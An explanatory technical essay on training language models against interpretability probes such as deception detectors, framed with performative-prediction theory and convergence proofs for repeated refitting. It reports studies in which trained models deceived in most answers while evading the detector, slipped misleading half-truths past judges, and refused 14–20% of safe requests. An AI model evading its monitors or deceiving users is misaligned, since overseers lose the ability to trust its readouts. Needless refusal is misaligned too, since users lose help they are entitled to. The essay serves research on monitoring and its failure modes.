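# Training a Model on Its Own Interpretability Readout: When Repeated Refitting Settles, and Whether the Result Is Faithful

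## What happens when a readout becomes a training target

Interpretability research studies what an AI model represents internally and how it reaches its outputs. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. An interpretability tool takes the activations and returns a *readout*, which may be a number, such as the estimated chance that an answer is deceptive, or a sentence that explains the answer. Developers mostly use readouts to study and monitor models, but they can also train a model on one, for example by rewarding the model when its deception score is low. The developer fitted the tool to the model before this training changed it, so someone has to check the tool on the changed model and perhaps refit it. If training then continues against the refitted tool, the model changes again and the tool needs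 another check.

The loop matters more at the end of 2026 than it did a year or two ago because developers are losing an easier way to monitor their models, which is to read the chain of thought a model writes out before it answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team worries that more and more of a model's thinking doesn't appear in the text. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published that week by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported the same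 trend. OpenAI already uses activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). A company that relies on activations in this way has a lot to lose if training makes them unreliable, which is why some researchers oppose any training on interpretability tools.

### Probes and their labels

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each token (a word or a piece of one), it produces a vector of activations, h. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes such a vector and estimates whether some property is present. The common kind is a logistic regression:

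score = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies the function σ to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an answer's activations lie along that direction, the higher its score. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b, but not the language model, until the scores agree as closely as possible with a set of labelled examples.

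Fitting a probe does not take many examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used 500 for each probe. They had a small model, Gemma-3-1B, respond to toxic user comments, averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, and used a separate text classifier to label the response as toxic or not. They fitted one probe per layer and kept the layer whose probe did best on held-out examples.

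Deception is harder to label than toxicity because the label depends on what the model had reason to believe, which the wording alone does not reveal. One method, used in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), is to record the activations on a factual statement twice, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, put the truth in the prompt instead. In one example, the model is the assistant of an entertainment app, and its prompt includes an internal log showing that on 1 September a faulty filter led the app to recommend age-inappropriate content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with the recommendations. The model admits the incident in the truthful answer,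 but in the deceptive one it denies that there was an incident and adds that usage is up 12%. The dataset has about 65,000 such examples, and an answer counts as deceptive when the context directly contradicts it.

The developer picks a threshold score above which the detector flags an answer as deceptive. The *true positive rate* is the share of deceptive answers that score above the threshold, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest answers that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. When Cundy and Gleave let their detector's false positive rate rise from 0 to 25%, its true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%. *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A perfect detector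 has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it can stay the same when training lowers the scores enough that a fixed threshold stops working. Suppose two deceptive answers score 0.8 and 0.7, two honest ones score 0.3 and 0.2, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Training lowers the four scores to 0.4, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05. The AUROC is still 1, but the alarm now misses both deceptive answers. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but not if the deceptive answers had scored below the honest ones.

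An AUROC far below 0.5 looks like the signature of a model that hides the truth, but it can also come from the labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the model should report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the rules prescribe" are always the same, so a probe fitted only there could be measuring either. With rivals the two are opposites. On a model that reinforcement learning had taught to deceive rivals every time, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The model's activations still carried the secret bit. (The prompt states the bit outright, so these probes may simply be picking up a retained copy of it.)

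### Ways to train on a score

In *reinforcement learning* the model writes answers, some scoring rule assigns each answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. Cundy and Gleave used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the rest of its group. Left alone, such training can drive a model into odd corners, for instance a stock phrase that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training:

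return = R(y, x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

R(y, x) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the reference model. The *KL divergence* measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for answers are. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers written by π, so it is zero when the two models agree exactly. β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π₀.

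*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a reward during training. It works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimizes the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The loss falls when the model, compared with the reference, gives more probability to the chosen answer and less to the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz used a probe to select these answers. They had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, then took the one with the lowest toxicity score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected.

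GRPO is *on-policy*, meaning that each update uses answers generated by the current model. DPO in these experiments is *off-policy*, meaning that the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs collected beforehand. On-policy training gives the model feedback on its latest answers, including any that happen to evade a detector, and the next update makes those more likely. A fixed set of pairs gives the model much less chance to find such answers.

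Wehner and Fritz also added the probe's score directly to the ordinary training loss, then calculated which small change to each weight would lower it. This training acts on the activations themselves, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

### One probe, one model, several rounds

In the example of the app and its finance chief, the developer collects truthful and deceptive answers, records the activations and fits a probe. The developer then trains the model for low probe scores, alongside whatever else the training rewards, such as the approval of users who like good news. To check the probe, the developer gives the trained model fresh questions, has a judge with access to the internal log label the answers, and compares the labels with the probe's scores. If the probe has got worse, the developer refits it on the new activations. A round consists of one training and one refitting.

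Suppose that after the first training, the answer to the finance chief gets a low deception score. The model may now be admitting the incident, or it may still be denying it with activations that have moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The score is equally low in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Cundy and Gleave obtained honest models under some training settings, but under others the models evaded the detector and deceived in more than 85% of their answers. Their reward scheme favored lies that the detector missed. A truthful answer earned 1, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2, on the assumption that hurried human raters prefer a pleasant falsehood they fail to notice. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a similar failure for harmful requests. When the probe stayed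 fixed, the training loss could fall to zero while the model continued to comply, although new probes fitted from scratch could still detect the harmfulness.

This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A low probe score was evidence of honesty only while the model was not being trained to lower it.

A low score may also mean that the model has stopped being useful, since a model that refuses to answer doesn't deceive the user but doesn't help them either. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), models trained with a reward from a probe on a fixed copy of the starting model refused 14–20% of the safe requests in a standard test.

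Wehner and Fritz ran a round of this kind with toxicity in place of deception. DPO with a single probe reduced the share of toxic responses from 23% to 14%. Afterwards, the probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.938 for probes held out of training and 0.926 for newly refitted probes, so the model had not learned to evade its probe. Oddly, AUROC was lower when a text classifier chose the pairs and no probe was involved, at 0.866 for the held-out probes and 0.770 for the refitted ones. Training can shift what a probe measures even when it doesn't target the probe. These results come from one run of a small model, with toxicity rates measured on 100 prompts, and toxicity is already visible in the text. Wehner and Fritz also did not train against the refitted probes, so the experiment doesn't show where further rounds would have led.

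A developer who refits a probe after each round of training and sees the readout jump cannot assume that a change in the model caused it, because refitting can also change the readout. Jayabahu compared two probes on the same Llama model with its weights unchanged, one refitted under a particular system prompt and the other kept from a reference prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

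### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists and sociologists encountered this kind of loop long before language models. When a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example and calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Traffic forecasts that redirect drivers are also performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses another example, an election forecast that changes how people vote.

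The bank will eventually find that its predictions no longer fit its data, and it will refit its predictor on recent loans. The new predictor leads to new rates, the new rates change who defaults, and the data shift again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this cycle ends. It ends if the bank reaches a *stable point*, a predictor that stays the same when refitted on the data it produces.

In the deception case, the probe corresponds to the bank's predictor, the language model's answers and activations to the borrowers, and training to the interest rate. This comparison is an inference, since Perdomo and colleagues had populations of people in mind, and a neural network under training may not behave like one. The effects also differ in direction, because a high interest rate pushes borrowers towards the predicted default, while training pushes the model away from whatever the probe flags.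 The theory covers both cases because it assumes only that the data depend on the predictor in use.

A stable point is partly good for the bank, because its predictor then has the lowest possible loss on the defaults that actually occur, but the customers may still be worse off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, and showed that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

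The developer is in a weaker position than the bank, which can see a missed repayment in its accounts whatever it predicted, because a lie is recorded only if somebody catches it. Suppose the judge who labels answers for refitting recognizes a flat denial but lets a misleading half-truth pass. Training removes the denials, and the model instead tells the finance chief that "recommendations were reviewed in September as part of routine work". The judge labels this honest and the refitted probe gives it a low score, so further training corrects nothing and the next round produces the same probe and the same model.

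That readout is *self-consistent*, meaning that the loop that uses it reproduces it, but it is not *faithful*. A faithful readout agrees with what the current model computes or does, as shown by evidence that does not come from the readout. Checking what the model computes can require different evidence from checking what it does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe tests whether a property can be decoded from the activations, so a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model does not use the property at all. A score that agrees with the model's lies may be enough for an alarm about lying, but a claim about why the model lied also needs evidence about what the model computed.

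We can therefore ask whether any such loop settles, and whether the readout is faithful where it does. Answering one question does not answer the other. The loop with the careless judge settles on a false readout, and a loop that never settles may still produce, in each round, a probe that is accurate for that round's model.

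## Writing the loop as a performative prediction problem

No published paper appears to apply performative prediction to interpretability tools, so every link between the two is an inference. To make the comparison with the bank precise, we first have to specify how the model's activations and answers depend on the probe.

### The distribution map

Ordinary machine learning fits a predictor to data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed source with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear once a predictor with parameters θ is in use. For the bank, D(θ) describes applicants' finances and repayments under the interest rates that the predictor leads to.

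For a linear probe, θ consists of the weights w and the constant b. One data point is a pair z = (h, y), where h holds the activations on an answer and y is its label, 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. To draw a data point from D(θ), the developer would:

1. train the starting model with probe θ as part of the training signal;
2. give the trained model a question from a fixed set;
3. record the activations h on its answer;
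4. have the judge label the answer y.

D(θ) therefore depends on the whole training recipe. If the developer weakens the KL penalty, swaps GRPO for DPO or uses a more careful judge, the same probe will lead to different data, so the loop has a new distribution map. The theory applies to a single map that stays the same from round to round.

Labels are a problem because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out, anyone with a reliable automatic way to get them would not need the classifier. Cundy and Gleave fitted their detector on only 5% of the dataset, using simulated expensive labellers who recognize every lie. Cheap labellers, who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it, supplied the preferences for the rest. To measure deception after training, Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o judge the answers, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. A developer who refitted a probe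 on GPT-4o's labels would be fitting it partly to GPT-4o's mistakes, and D(θ) would include those mistakes as well as the activations.

The map also depends on how much information about the probe reaches the model. When Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the training loss, the updates depended on the exact values of w. When they used the probe to choose answer pairs for DPO, only its ranking of the answers mattered. Doubling w and b leaves that ranking unchanged, so it would yield the same pairs and the same model. Similarly, people usually see a bank's decisions but not the weights behind them.

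To limit how strongly the data can respond, Perdomo and colleagues call a map *ε-sensitive* if, for any two predictors θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side contains the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, the predictor has no effect on its data. If ε is large, a small change to the probe can produce a very different model.

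### Risk, stability and optimality

A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong predictor θ is on data point z. Probes usually have a logarithmic loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. In a performative setting we have to say whose data we average the loss over. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* keeps this clear by using two symbols, θ_D for the predictor that shaped the data and θ_M for the predictor under evaluation. The *decoupled performative risk* is

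DPR(θ_D, θ_M) = average of ℓ(z; θ_M) over z drawn from D(θ_D)

In the running case, this is the loss of probe θ_M on a model trained against probe θ_D. The *performative risk* uses the same predictor in both places:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ)

This is how badly a probe does on the model that was trained against it.

We can picture the decoupled risk as a grid with a column for each trained model and a row for each probe. The performative risks lie on the diagonal, where each probe is evaluated on the model trained against it. Refitting means choosing the probe with the lowest loss in the current model's column. Training against that probe then produces a new model with its own column, where the same probe may do much worse. So even if a refitted probe scores well on held-out answers from the current model, we still don't know its performative risk, because no model has yet been trained against it.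 This is the case for Wehner and Fritz's refitted toxicity probes.

A *performatively stable point* is a predictor that is the best one for the data it produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes DPR(θ_PS, θ)

The formal name for the cycle of training and refitting is *repeated risk minimization*. Each new probe θ_{t+1} is the θ that minimizes DPR(θ_t, θ), so refitting returns a performatively stable probe unchanged.

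A *performative optimum* has the lowest performative risk of all predictors:

θ_PO = the θ that minimizes DPR(θ, θ)

In the grid, a stable probe is the best in its own column, and an optimal probe is the best on the diagonal. Stability is therefore much easier to check, because the developer only has to confirm that no other probe does better on the current model's data. To check optimality, the developer would have to know how well every other probe would do on a model trained against that probe. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the predictor, even if a different predictor would have a lower loss on the data it would itself give rise to.

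Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split performative risk into two parts. If φ is the predictor now in use and θ a candidate to replace it, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the candidate's loss on the current data, and reducing it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss once the data respond to the candidate, and reducing it is *steering*. A probe can improve by reading the current model better or by steering training toward a model that is easier to read. Wehner and Fritz suggest that steering may have occurred in their DPO training, strengthening the signal that the probe relies on.

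Steering a model toward readability does not necessarily make it honest. A model that lies in every answer is perfectly readable, because a probe that always outputs "deceptive" is never wrong about it. Performative risk counts only errors about the label, so any incentive for honesty has to come from the training reward.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a visible mark X, which is +1 or −1. The predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, but the true probability depends on θ too:

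chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The coin's own bias is μ, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the toss. The outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and start with a predictor that ignores the mark, θ = 0. When X = +1, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the best fit is θ = 0.1. Once that predictor is in use, the chance of heads rises to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63, and refitting gives θ = 0.13. The next two refits give 0.139 and about 0.142. Each refit follows the rule

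new θ = μ + ε × old θ

and the values stop changing when the old and new θ are equal:

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.143

For the optimum, we need the average loss of each θ on the tosses it produces itself. Working out the squared error gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ²

This is lowest at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25

The performative risk is about 0.230 at the stable point and 0.225 at the optimum. The optimal forecast has a lower loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Refitting doesn't settle at the optimum because each refit treats the current tosses as given. A developer who started at the optimum, 0.25, would get 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.175 from the first refit, and later refits would move closer to the stable point, 0.143.

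### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating readouts

The coin forecast is self-fulfilling, since predicting heads makes heads more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, shows it prominently and so gets the visitor to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers switch to a road that is predicted to be clear and fill it up.

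Training a model for a low deception score creates *self-defeating* feedback, as in the traffic forecast example. The probe flags a kind of answer and training makes that kind of answer rarer, so the probe's earlier warning no longer describes the model. This happens whether the model has stopped lying or has only learned to evade the probe.

Feedback is *self-fulfilling* when training pushes the model to match the tool's readout. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) aims to make a model's written reasoning match what interpretability tools find inside it. In one task, the prompt hints at an answer, and a linear probe estimates from the activations at the answer letter whether the hint influenced the model. If the probe indicates that it did, the written reasoning should mention the hint's influence.

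If a probe of this kind reports an influence that wasn't there, training could still teach the model to write that it had followed the hint. A developer who then checked the probe against the written reasoning would find perfect agreement, because training had produced it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* avoids this problem by taking the probe's labels from behavior, comparing the probability the model gives to the suggested answer with and without the hint. It also checks separately whether the hint switches the model's answer. If the labels came from the written reasoning, the loop could confirm any readout that the model had learned to repeat.

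The sensitivity ε doesn't distinguish self-fulfilling from self-defeating feedback, because it measures how far the data move but not in which direction. If we reverse the coin's response, so that the chance of heads is 1/2 + 0.1X − 0.3θX, the sensitivity is still 0.3. But refitting from θ = 0 gives 0.1, 0.07, 0.079 and 0.076, which alternate above and below the stable point of 0.1/1.3 ≈ 0.077. The optimum is 0.1/1.6 ≈ 0.063, which is below the stable point, whereas the self-fulfilling coin's optimum was above its stable point. A developer who sees a probe's weights swing back and forth between rounds may therefore be looking at self-defeating feedback.

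### Strategic classification and the KL penalty

Among the cases that the theory already covers, *strategic classification* comes closest to a model in training. In this setting people change their features to get a better result from a classifier, as when a loan applicant closes some credit lines before applying. Each person starts with features x and chooses new features x′ that maximize utility minus cost. Perdomo and colleagues used

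−θ · x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε)

The first term rewards a low predicted risk of default, and the second makes large changes expensive. At the best choice, moving a little further would cost exactly as much as it gained, which happens at

x′ = x − εθ

Each person shifts their features in the direction opposite to the classifier's weights, and shifts them further when they are easier to change. If the bank replaces θ with θ′, each person's features shift by ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the map is ε-sensitive. In a simulation with credit data on 18,357 people, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines.

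In this simple version, every applicant's raw score, θ · x, falls by the same amount, ε‖θ‖². With weights of 2 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the drop is 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. The applicants keep their ranking, so AUROC doesn't change, but a threshold set before the drop is now too high.

A model trained with a KL penalty has a similar objective, R(y, x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with the reward in place of utility and the penalty in place of the cost of change. Near the reference model, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, as the applicants' cost does, so 1/β corresponds to ε and a weak penalty allows a large response.

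If training found the exact maximum of this objective, the model would give each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(R(y, x)/β)

Cundy and Gleave give a reward of 2 for a lie the detector misses and 1 for the truth. With these rewards, training would multiply the odds of the missed lie against the truth by exp(1/β). If the reference model tells such a lie once for every 1,000 truthful answers, β = 1 raises the odds to about 1 in 368, and β = 0.1 raises them to about 22 to 1 in favor of the lie. Real training only approximates this maximum, but the calculation shows how reducing the penalty tenfold can turn a rare lie into the usual answer.

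The comparison with applicants is imperfect because the KL penalty applies to changes in the model's answer probabilities, while the penalty on strategic agents applies to changes in the features that the classifier reads. If the probe reads the trained model's own activations, the model could in principle evade it without any KL penalty by changing those activations while keeping its answer probabilities the same. Cundy and Gleave's detector reads the original model's activations, so the trained model can lower the detector's score only by writing different text, which the KL penalty discourages.

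Another difference is that in strategic classification a person's features change but the label stays the same, so an applicant who games the score is as likely to default as before. In the running case this describes evasion, where the model still denies the incident to the finance chief and only its activations have changed. If the model admits the incident instead, the label changes too. A general distribution map covers both outcomes, but x′ = x − εθ covers only evasion, so an analysis that uses this formula assumes that the model won't become honest.

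### Models with a history

Perdomo and colleagues' framework requires that the same predictor produce the same data whenever it is in use. A developer can roughly satisfy this by starting every round from the original model and training it against the latest probe. But developers may well continue from the last checkpoint to keep the earlier training, and the data then depend on every probe the model has trained against. If a developer reused the first round's probe, its data would come from a model that had also trained against all the later probes.

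Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to populations with a memory. They replaced the distribution map with a *transition map*,

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

where d_t is the distribution of the data in round t. It depends on the current predictor and on the previous distribution. In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the population responds to the new predictor in each round and the rest stays as it was:

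Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t) = (1 − δ) · d_{t−1} + δ · D(θ_t)

A stable point becomes a *stable pair* of a predictor and a distribution. The distribution must stay the same while the predictor is in use, and the predictor must be the best one for that distribution. In the deception loop, this means that further training against the same probe leaves the model's data unchanged, and refitting on those data returns the same probe.

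Memory can stop a loop from settling. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the data in each round are a single number,

d_t = 1 + ε · d_{t−1} + ε · θ_t

and refitting sets the next θ equal to d_t. With ε = 0.6 and a start at θ = 1 and d = 1, the predictor goes to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing. Without the memory term, the data would be 1 + 0.6θ and the same start would give 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, on the way to 2.5. With memory, refitting converges only if ε is below 1/2, and without it any ε below 1 is enough.

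This happens because memory lets effects build up. If the predictor stayed fixed, the data would settle at (1 + 0.6θ)/0.4, so a change of 1 in θ eventually moves the data by 1.5. A developer who measured the response after one round would see a change of only 0.6. The same could happen with a language model if each round of training starts from the last checkpoint and adds to the changes from earlier rounds.

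Brown and colleagues also studied a delayed procedure, which refits the predictor only after the data have settled. In a simulation with three groups of loan applicants that responded at different speeds, the delayed procedure needed fewer refits when the response was weak or moderate, but more rounds overall. For a probe, this would mean training the model against the same probe until the model stops changing, then refitting the probe. That makes the data easier to interpret, but it also gives the model more time to learn answers that the probe misses.

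Their guarantees require the influence of the past to fade, so that one fixed predictor leads to the same distribution from any starting point. A language model may well violate this. If an honest model and one that already evades the probe are both trained against it, both start with low scores. The probe therefore puts no pressure on either to change, and the two can remain different however long training lasts. A KL penalty toward a shared reference model would pull them closer together, but this effect disappears if the developer resets the reference to the latest checkpoint in each round.

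Other work relaxes the setting. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) lets each new sample depend on the previous one as well as on the current predictor, while the learner updates continuously. This is closer to a developer adjusting the probe during training than to one waiting until the end of a round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of predictors. Its framework also covers changes unrelated to the predictor, such as changes in a model that training rewards for pleasing users.

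With so few assumptions, the data may never settle, so Farina and Perdomo use a weaker definition of stability. They call a sequence of predictors stable if its average loss over many rounds is almost as low as that of the best single predictor, chosen in hindsight and scored on the same data. They proved that a large family of standard learning algorithms achieves this. For a developer, this stability would mean that no fixed probe would have done much better on the models that actually appeared. But the probes could still keep changing, and their loss could be high if no fixed probe works well across those models.

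The theory is also harder to apply because there is only one model. A bank deals with thousands of borrowers, whose individual quirks average out. Two training runs with the same probe but different random seeds may produce one honest model and one evasive one, and a developer who does only one run sees only one of the possible outcomes, even after collecting thousands of answers from that model.

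Developers, unlike banks, can measure parts of D(θ) directly. They can restore the original checkpoint and train it again against a different probe, with several seeds for each probe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* found no study that had recorded a distribution map by deploying one real predictor after another, because people take a long time to respond and experiments on them can be costly or unethical.

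## When repeated refitting converges

In the coin example, each refit moved θ only 30% as far as the previous one, so the values settled. In the example with memory, the values kept growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which refitting is certain to settle. The condition compares how much the data change when the predictor changes with how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit.

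### Curvature, smoothness and sensitivity

A loss is *γ-strongly convex* if, for every data point z and any two predictors θ and θ′,

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′) · (θ − θ′) + (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ′‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each parameter. The first two terms on the right describe a flat surface that touches the loss at θ′. The loss must rise above that surface at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ. Such a loss is bowl-shaped and has exactly one lowest point. If γ is 0, the loss is only convex and may have flat stretches where many predictors are equally good.

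A loss is *β-jointly smooth* if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the predictor, and by at most β per unit of change in the data point. (The weight of the KL penalty is also usually called β, but the two are unrelated.) For refitting, only the second half matters, as Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, make explicit:

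‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β · ‖z − z′‖

For a probe, β limits how much a shift in the activations or labels can tilt the loss.

The third quantity is the sensitivity ε, which limits the earth mover's distance between the data that two probes produce. If training shifts every activation vector by 0.01, the old and new data may share no points, but the earth mover's distance between them is at most 0.01.

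### The contraction theorem

Let G(θ) be the probe we get by training the model against θ and refitting on the result. In their Theorem 3.5, Perdomo and colleagues proved that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

So one round of refitting multiplies the distance between two probes by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated refitting converges to a unique stable point from any starting probe.

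The refitted probe G(θ′) minimizes the average loss on the data from θ′, so the gradient of that loss is zero at G(θ′). Replacing those data with the data from θ moves the points by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, which changes the gradient at G(θ′) by at most β times that amount. The new gradient there therefore has size at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Because the loss has curvature at least γ, its gradient at distance r from the minimum has size at least γr. G(θ′) is therefore at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ from the new minimum, G(θ).

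A map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point (this is Banach's fixed-point theorem). Refitting leaves that point where it is and brings every other probe closer to it, so after t rounds

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

Suppose γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.2. The threshold γ/β is 0.5, and each round shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most 40% of its previous value. If the first probe is 8 units from the stable point, getting within 0.01 of it requires 0.4^t × 8 ≤ 0.01, which takes 8 rounds. With ε = 0.45, the factor is 0.9 and the same accuracy takes 64 rounds. With ε = 0.495, it takes 666. Each round includes training a language model, so the slower loops would take too long to be practical, even though the theorem guarantees that they converge.

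No proof from the same assumptions can improve on the rate (εβ/γ)^t by more than a constant factor, because Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, constructed a problem that meets all the assumptions and converges no faster. The coin also converges at exactly this rate, which is 0.3^t because its squared loss has β/γ = 1 and its ε is 0.3.

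### What happens without the assumptions

Perdomo and colleagues' Example 3.4 uses squared loss to fit a predictor θ between 0 and 1 to an outcome that is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. As a crude analogy, a developer could have a detector that gives a single number, the estimated share of a model's answers that are lies. If the estimate is at least half, the developer turns on a penalty and the model never lies. If it is lower, the developer leaves the penalty off and the model always lies. Starting from an estimate of 0, the model always lies, so refitting gives 1. The developer then turns on the penalty, the model stops lying, and refitting gives 0, so the estimates alternate between 1 and 0 forever. There is no stable point because no estimate equals the share of lies that results from it.

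The jump at 1/2 causes the trouble, because a tiny change in θ there changes all the data, and no finite ε can describe that. Farina and Perdomo point out that such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold, as when a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Cundy and Gleave's reward scheme also has a threshold, since the reward for a lie depends on whether the detector catches it. A slight change to the detector can therefore flip the reward for a borderline lie. If few answers lie near the threshold, the data as a whole may still change gradually. But if the model relies on one stock lie, its behavior could change abruptly when that lie crosses the threshold.

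Without strong convexity, repeated refitting can fail to converge even when the data depend only slightly on the model. In Proposition 3.6, Perdomo and colleagues use the loss βyθ, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is ε times the current θ. Each refit holds y fixed, so the loss is a straight line in θ and, unless y is 0, is lowest at one end of the range. If θ starts at 0.01, y is positive, the line slopes upward and the best fit is −1. Then y is negative, the line slopes downward and the best fit is 1. The fits keep alternating between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, however small. There is a stable point at 0, but refitting never reaches it unless it starts there.

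A sharp kink in the loss can have the same effect, even if the loss is strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the fits alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 when ε is 0.1.

Finally, refitting can fail to converge because the outcome responds too strongly to the model. With squared loss and outcome 1 + εθ, each refit gives 1 + ε × old θ. If ε = 1.5 and θ starts at 0, the fits are 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and they keep growing. If ε = 1, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists.

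Perdomo and colleagues proved in Proposition 4.1 that if the developer caps the weights, a stable point exists for any convex, continuous loss and any finite ε. But the developer may learn little from it. In the example with ε = 1, a cap of 10 makes refitting stop at 10 only because θ can't go any higher. A stable point can also be hard to find. According to Farina and Perdomo, once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, finding even one is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method.

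These are worst cases, and a loop that doesn't meet the condition may still settle. In the credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues set γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee required ε below about 0.027. Of the ε values they tried, only 0.01 met this requirement. When they updated the predictor with single gradient steps instead of full refits, none of the values met the corresponding condition, but the predictor still converged for small ε. It diverged for large ε.

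### Gradient steps and limited data

A developer may prefer to adjust the probe a little at a time. In *repeated gradient descent*, each update is one step of size η down the average gradient on the current data:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · average of ∇ℓ(z; θ_t) over z drawn from D(θ_t)

Theorem 3.8 of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees convergence to the stable point if η is at most 2/(β + γ) and

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

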